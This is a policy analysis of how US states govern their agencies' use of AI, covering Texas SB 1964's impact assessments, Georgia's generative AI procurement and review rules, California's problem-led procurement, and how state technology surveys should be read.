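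In June 2025, Texas enacted *H.B. No. 149*, which creates a new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. The law applies beyond state agencies to people who do business in Texas or who develop or deploy AI there. It also sets up a program for testing AI systems and lets the attorney general seek penalties, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). Another bill (Texas Legislature, 2025) proposed an advisory council and agency inventory much like the earlier ones, with a report due in December 2026. Texas also enacted Senate Bill 1964 on agencies' use of AI, which CSG's 50-State Scan cites. The earlier council may have influenced some of this legislation, but the order of events alone cannot show how much.

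Governor Kay Ivey created Alabama's task force by executive order in February 2024. In her State of the State address that year, she said Alabama would "ensure that AI is used properly", according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence*. Later in 2024, Mississippi's group studied Alabama and 10 other states before Reeves issued his order. Mississippi did not say what, if anything, it took from Alabama.

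There is less sign that the task force had an effect in Alabama itself, which Code for America rated low two years after Ivey's order. The state might have scored even lower without the task force, but the ratings are a reason not to treat creating one as evidence that agencies have changed.

The link between advice and legislation is clearer in Connecticut. Its working group issued a final report in February 2024, and legislators had already put many of the recommendations into a broad AI bill, according to MultiState. Two of the group's three chairs were legislators, which probably made that easier. Agencies would still not have to follow the bill unless it passed.

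### What chosen examples can establish

Examples are most useful for showing that something is workable. Mississippi got an answer about AI from every agency on its list, though it needed two deadlines and a lot of follow-up. Connecticut's legislature agreed to make agencies assess AI before using it.

Examples are much weaker evidence of what is typical, because lists of them leave out states that did nothing. In spring 2026, Michigan's legislature was only starting to consider how the state's 19 agencies use AI, according to Route Fifty's *Artificial intelligence creates a brave new world for state agencies in Michigan* (2026). A representative had introduced a bill in late April to create a three-member AI governing board, almost three years after Texas and Connecticut passed their laws. A legislator who saw only CSG South's examples could easily have thought that most states were further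 along.

These examples also don't show whether public services improved. The closest to a result is from Pennsylvania, where more than a dozen agencies tested AI for tasks such as drafting messages and analyzing permit data. Employees reported saving time, according to the governor's spokesman. They may well have, but a resident waiting for a permit benefits only if the agency uses that time to issue permits faster or with fewer mistakes. The state could check this by comparing waiting times and error rates before and after an office adopted the tool, preferably alongside those of a similar office that had not yet adopted it.

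## Rules for buying, staff use and risk, and what surveys say of them

CSG's 50-State Scan highlighted two measures on government's own use of AI. Texas Senate Bill 1964 binds state agencies and local governments, while Louisiana House Resolution 320 only makes a request.

### Texas Senate Bill 1964

Senator Parker, the bill's author, argued that existing law did too little to protect transparency, accountability and individual rights when government uses AI, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The House passed the bill by 104 votes to 6, and it took effect on September 1, 2025.

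The strictest rules in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are AI systems specifically intended to make a consequential decision on their own or to be a controlling factor in one. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to a government service. A factor is controlling if it could change the outcome, or if officials rely on it without meaningful human consideration.

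The definition leaves out systems intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already completed
- do preparatory work for an assessment that feeds into a consequential decision
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them

The exception for preparatory work could be broad. A benefits agency that uses AI to summarize applications for its caseworkers could call that preparation, even though a summary that omits a medical expense might cause a family to lose its food assistance. A chatbot that only answers questions would probably not face heightened scrutiny either, because it isn't meant to make decisions. The agency would still have to post a standard notice about the chatbot, since the notice requirement covers all public-facing AI.

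The agency or its vendor must write an impact assessment for a heightened scrutiny system, covering the risks of unlawful harm, the system's limitations and how it handles information. "Unlawful harm" means illegal harm to a member of a protected class, so it excludes ordinary mistakes that affect everyone alike. The state must also set minimum standards that require agencies to document security risks and performance before launch and after any material change.

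The impact assessments are confidential. That may make agencies and vendors more candid about flaws, but it also prevents residents and journalists from checking the assessments. In Connecticut, the public inventory at least shows whether an assessment was done.

The law also restored the agency inventory that Texas lost when its first advisory council expired. Under the law, a vendor that breaks the rules has 30 days to fix the problem after the attorney general notifies it, and another 30 after the agency warns that it intends to void the contract. The comptroller may bar a vendor that loses more than one contract this way. Two months is a long time if a system is wrongly denying people benefits, although the attorney general can go to court sooner.

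Texas has put much of this into practice. In February 2026, the board of its Department of Information Resources adopted a code of ethics and minimum standards, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The department also published a template for the public notices. Every agency completed a review to identify which of its applications use AI and which involve heightened scrutiny. But agencies do not have to send their finished notices to the department, so inaccurate ones will be harder to catch.

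### Staff training and human review

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Resolution No. 320* (2025) asks the state's education department and education boards to promote AI education for students and encourage AI training for faculty and staff. It also encourages schools to consider ready-made courses, which could help districts that have nobody to write their own. It provides no money, sets no deadline and requires no report. It covers only education, so it would not help a caseworker at a benefits agency.

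CSG South's five conclusions from southern legislation in 2023 included AI literacy and human review. But none of the southern measures on its slides deals with staff training, so the evidence for a regional consensus on literacy looks weak.

A 2022 Alabama measure gives a clear example of a human review requirement. It allows police to use a facial recognition match alongside other evidence, but not as the sole basis for an arrest. This rule is fairly easy to check because the case file should show the other evidence. A general instruction to "review" an AI recommendation is much harder to check, since a caseworker could approve hundreds without reading any closely.

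Under a separate statute, Texas now requires certain state and local employees to complete certified AI training every year. By early May 2026, the Department of Information Resources had received 87 applications from training programs, certified 57 and rejected 21, Industry Insider reported. The rejections suggest that the certification standard has some force, but they do not show whether the training makes employees better at spotting wrong answers.

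### Georgia's policy on generative AI

Georgia has put its rules on buying, staff use and risk into one document, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use* (2025). The policy, numbered SS-25-001, took effect on July 1, 2025. It covers most executive-branch agencies but not the university system, the state defense department or departments headed by elected constitutional officers.

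The policy applies only to generative AI, whereas the Texas law treats a system according to what it helps decide. A machine learning model that scores benefit claims could therefore face heightened scrutiny in Texas but fall outside this policy. Georgia has a separate, older standard for AI in general.

An agency that wants to buy a chatbot must first submit a review form and get the authority's approval. The contract must cover audits, explanations of the system's output, documentation of the model, data retention and intellectual property. The policy provides no wording for these terms, so a small agency may need legal help. The policy also lets agencies choose to buy premium versions of commercial tools through normal purchasing. It is unclear how that fits with the rule that any purchase needs prior approval.

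The agency can test the chatbot in a sandbox, a controlled environment for trying software before wider use. The tests normally use data with no personal information and must include attempts to make the chatbot fail or behave unsafely. The agency then reports its findings and asks for approval to start a pilot or a full launch.

Employees have duties of their own:

- They must use state accounts for state business unless their agency's technology leaders authorize a personal email address.
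- They may not enter personal, health or other regulated data without formal approval from the authority's AI office.
- They must label AI-assisted content with the tool's name, a summary of the prompt and the name of the person who reviewed it.

Georgia also requires a qualified employee to check all AI-generated content before official use, and defines that employee as someone who would otherwise have been responsible for the content. The definition is sensible because that person is likely to recognize a correct answer.

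The rule works well for a letter that a caseworker drafts with AI, but it is much harder to apply to a live chatbot because nobody can approve each answer before a resident reads it. The policy also requires annual audits of accuracy, bias and security, and agencies must report significant incidents within 48 hours. But an agency can only report errors it knows about, and a chatbot could give wrong answers about eligibility for months before an audit finds them. Testing a sample of the chatbot's answers every week would be a better safeguard.

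### California's request for innovative ideas

A state buying technology normally writes detailed specifications, and vendors bid to meet them. Such specifications are difficult to write when officials do not yet know what the technology can do. For some generative AI projects, California has used a "request for innovative ideas", in which the state describes a problem and invites vendors to propose solutions. It issued requests on translation, call centers, traffic analysis, road safety and health facility inspections, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

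The call center request came from the state's tax and fee department, which handled more than 800,000 calls, emails and chats in the 2023 fiscal year. Its agents had to search long manuals on 41 tax and fee programs, sometimes while a customer waited. Vendors proposed AI that could search the manuals quickly and help agents answer customers. They tested their ideas in a state sandbox during the second half of 2024, and the state planned to move the successful ones into formal development.

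An advantage of this method is that the department can test the AI against the problem it was meant to solve. It can compare call lengths, waiting times and abandoned calls before and after introducing the AI, as long as it also checks that the answers are right. Keeping a human agent between the AI and the taxpayer adds some protection against mistakes.

The method also has drawbacks. Proposals are harder to compare when every vendor offers something different, and a company that helps shape a project may have an advantage when the state awards the larger contract. California would still need contract terms like Georgia's once it had chosen a product.

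### Two surveys of state technology directors

Few states had standard contract terms for AI when the National Association of State Technology Directors (NASTD) surveyed them in May 2024. NASTD's members are the IT directors and professionals who carry out policies set by state chief information officers (CIOs). Its executive director has a csg.org email address, which suggests a connection with CSG but does not by itself establish that NASTD is one of CSG's 11 affiliated organizations.

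NASTD sent its questions to the central IT authority in each of the 50 states, and 42 replied, according to Government Technology's *Where Are States Using AI?*. California, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Oregon did not reply. The survey topics included inventories, contract language, current uses and obstacles. Of the respondents, 67 percent reported an inventory and 9 percent had preferred contract language for AI. Perceived risk and limited staff knowledge were the main obstacles.

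In 95 percent of the responding states, the CIO led work on AI governance, while 36 percent had involved the legislature, according to StateScoop's *AI continues to excite many — but not all — state IT leaders*. One official complained that AI had "yet to deliver on a lot of what has been promised".

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that also represents public employees, repeated some of these figures in August 2025. AFT's *Artificial Intelligence in State Government* says 67 percent of states had completed an inventory, 62 percent of respondents were developing procurement language and 9 percent had it in place. These numbers match those in the Government Technology article, which it cites in a footnote.

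The wording is more of a problem, because the article and AFT, which repeated it faithfully, both made the states sound further along than their answers showed. NASTD asked the same questions again in 2025 and printed the old and new answers side by side in *Research Revisited* (2025). There, the 62 percent are states that answered "under consideration", which could mean anything from a draft contract to one meeting. The inventory question asks whether a state is "capturing" an inventory, so a state could answer yes before finishing one.

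Thirty-six states and the US Virgin Islands replied to the follow-up survey in October 2025. The share with an inventory rose to 70 percent, but this is weak evidence of progress because fewer governments replied. The percentages work out to about 28 governments that reported inventories in 2024 and 26 in 2025. California, Colorado and New York did not reply to either survey, and Georgia and Louisiana did not reply to the second.

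The increase in contract language, from 9 to 27 percent of respondents (about four governments to ten), is more convincing. Oregon and the Virgin Islands were the only new respondents, so several states must have adopted such language between the surveys. Another 62 percent were still considering it, the same share as the year before.

### Surveys of state CIOs and AI officers

NASCIO, the state CIOs' association, reports higher figures in *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), which 51 state and territory CIOs answered in the summer of 2025.

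| Survey | Respondents | Inventory | Contract terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NASTD, May 2024 | 42 | 67% | 9% |
| NASCIO, summer 2025 | 51 | 84% | 41% |
| NASTD, October 2025 | 37 | 70% | 27% |

The two associations asked different questions. NASCIO asked about generative AI and let CIOs tick "procurement terms and contract provisions", an option a state could choose after adding one clause to one contract, while NASTD asked about preferred contract language. The groups of respondents also differed, but that may not explain the whole gap in inventories. About 11 of NASTD's 37 respondents said they had no inventory, while only about eight of NASCIO's 51 left the inventory box empty, so some states probably gave different answers depending on who was asked.

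The NASCIO survey also shows that more states have written general principles than have dealt with particular problems. About 88 percent had rules on matters such as responsible use and security, but only 27 percent had addressed AI's impact on operations and the workforce. The figure for data governance rose from 24 percent to 53 percent in a year. Ninety percent of CIOs reported pilot projects, but only 25 percent had dedicated funding for generative AI.

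When NASCIO asked CIOs whether employees in their organizations used generative AI in their daily work, 82 percent said yes. Route Fifty's *Generative AI's state government use ticks up* (2025) reported this as 82 percent of the employees using it, but a CIO could truthfully answer yes if only a few did.

By November 2026 most states had put someone in charge of AI, but many of these officials lacked enough staff or a dedicated budget. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a NASCIO survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories. Of these officers, 97 percent said their state had AI policies or guidance, but 75 percent named a shortage of staff as one of their biggest challenges, and 56 percent said their state had no dedicated AI budget.

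Authority was also limited. Only 44 percent could set statewide AI policies and standards on their own, and another 16 percent shared that power. Just over half could enforce compliance. Code for America had similarly found in 2025 that relatively few states had a chief AI officer with executive authority.

NASCIO recommends giving these officers full authority to set and enforce standards. The officers clearly stand to gain from this, but the recommendation is still reasonable, because a rule like Georgia's 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents will achieve little if nobody can make agencies comply. However, a central office with three employees could delay projects if every one needed its approval.

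### What technology officials cannot report

All these surveys questioned officials who write or carry out the rules, and those officials have some reason to present their state as well prepared. Even an honest CIO will not know everything that happens in an agency. The Pew Charitable Trusts noted, for example, that state workers sometimes use their own free AI tools at work.

Frontline employees could also explain resistance that managers only observe. One CIO told NASCIO about "a surprising push back against AI" and said more people opposed it than wanted to use it. The opponents may fear for their jobs, or they may have tried the tools and found them unreliable. A state would need to respond differently to each concern, and could ask employees which they have. AFT wants workers to take part in decisions about adopting AI and the public to have access to impact assessments, which Texas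 law keeps confidential.

The surveys also leave out residents. Texas may learn something from them through a complaint page that its new law requires the attorney general to set up. The attorney general must report on the complaints to the legislature by November 30 of every even-numbered year. The complaints will give an incomplete picture because a person who loses a benefit may never learn that AI played a part.

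The surveys' largest omission is measured results. A CIO can report an inventory, a policy and a training course without knowing whether residents get correct decisions sooner. Code for America's 2026 ratings suggest this gap may be wide. Only 11 of 51 governments reached "Established" for implementation, although 84 percent of CIOs had reported an inventory the year before.

### Whether to use AI at all

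Even if all these rules work as intended, a state could still end up with a system it did not need. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, June 2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch criticize leaders who accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and plan how to use a system before deciding whether to use it. They point to sensitive areas such as health care, housing and policing, where a mistake can do lasting damage.

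The criticism applies to Texas and Georgia. Texas agencies must evaluate a system's purpose and risks, and Georgia agencies must get approval before buying one. But neither the Texas law nor the Georgia policy requires an agency to compare AI with a simpler solution. A benefits office with long phone queues might do better to hire more staff or rewrite a confusing form. California comes closer because its requests begin with a problem, although the state had already decided to look for a generative AI solution.

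Supporters of pilots can argue that a state often cannot know whether a tool is worthwhile until some employees have tried it. In Colorado, 150 employees from 18 agencies tested Google's Gemini, and more than a third of users said they saved at least six hours a week. Pennsylvania reported average savings of more than an hour a day from ChatGPT. Utah's CIO, Alan Fuller, was less sure, telling the Pew Charitable Trusts that the state pays more than twice as much per user for Gemini as for Google's entire office suite, which makes sense only if people keep using it. A small pilot is a cheap way to find out, especially if the state tracks actual use as well as asking people how much time they saved.

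A state may not be able to keep running a tool after a successful pilot. Massachusetts has moved 12 generative AI pilots into regular use, but Vermont's chief data and AI officer, Josiah Raiche, warned that supporting such projects can take up the time of a state's best developers, Route Fifty reported. An agency should consider the support a tool will need when deciding whether to continue.

Pilots are a good answer to Ozer and Hirsch's objection when AI is used for drafting or research, because an employee can throw away a bad draft. They are a much weaker answer when AI helps decide who gets food assistance, because a wrongful denial hurts a family just as much during a trial. For those decisions, an agency could first run the system on old cases whose correct outcomes it knows, and decide in advance what error rate would make it abandon the project.
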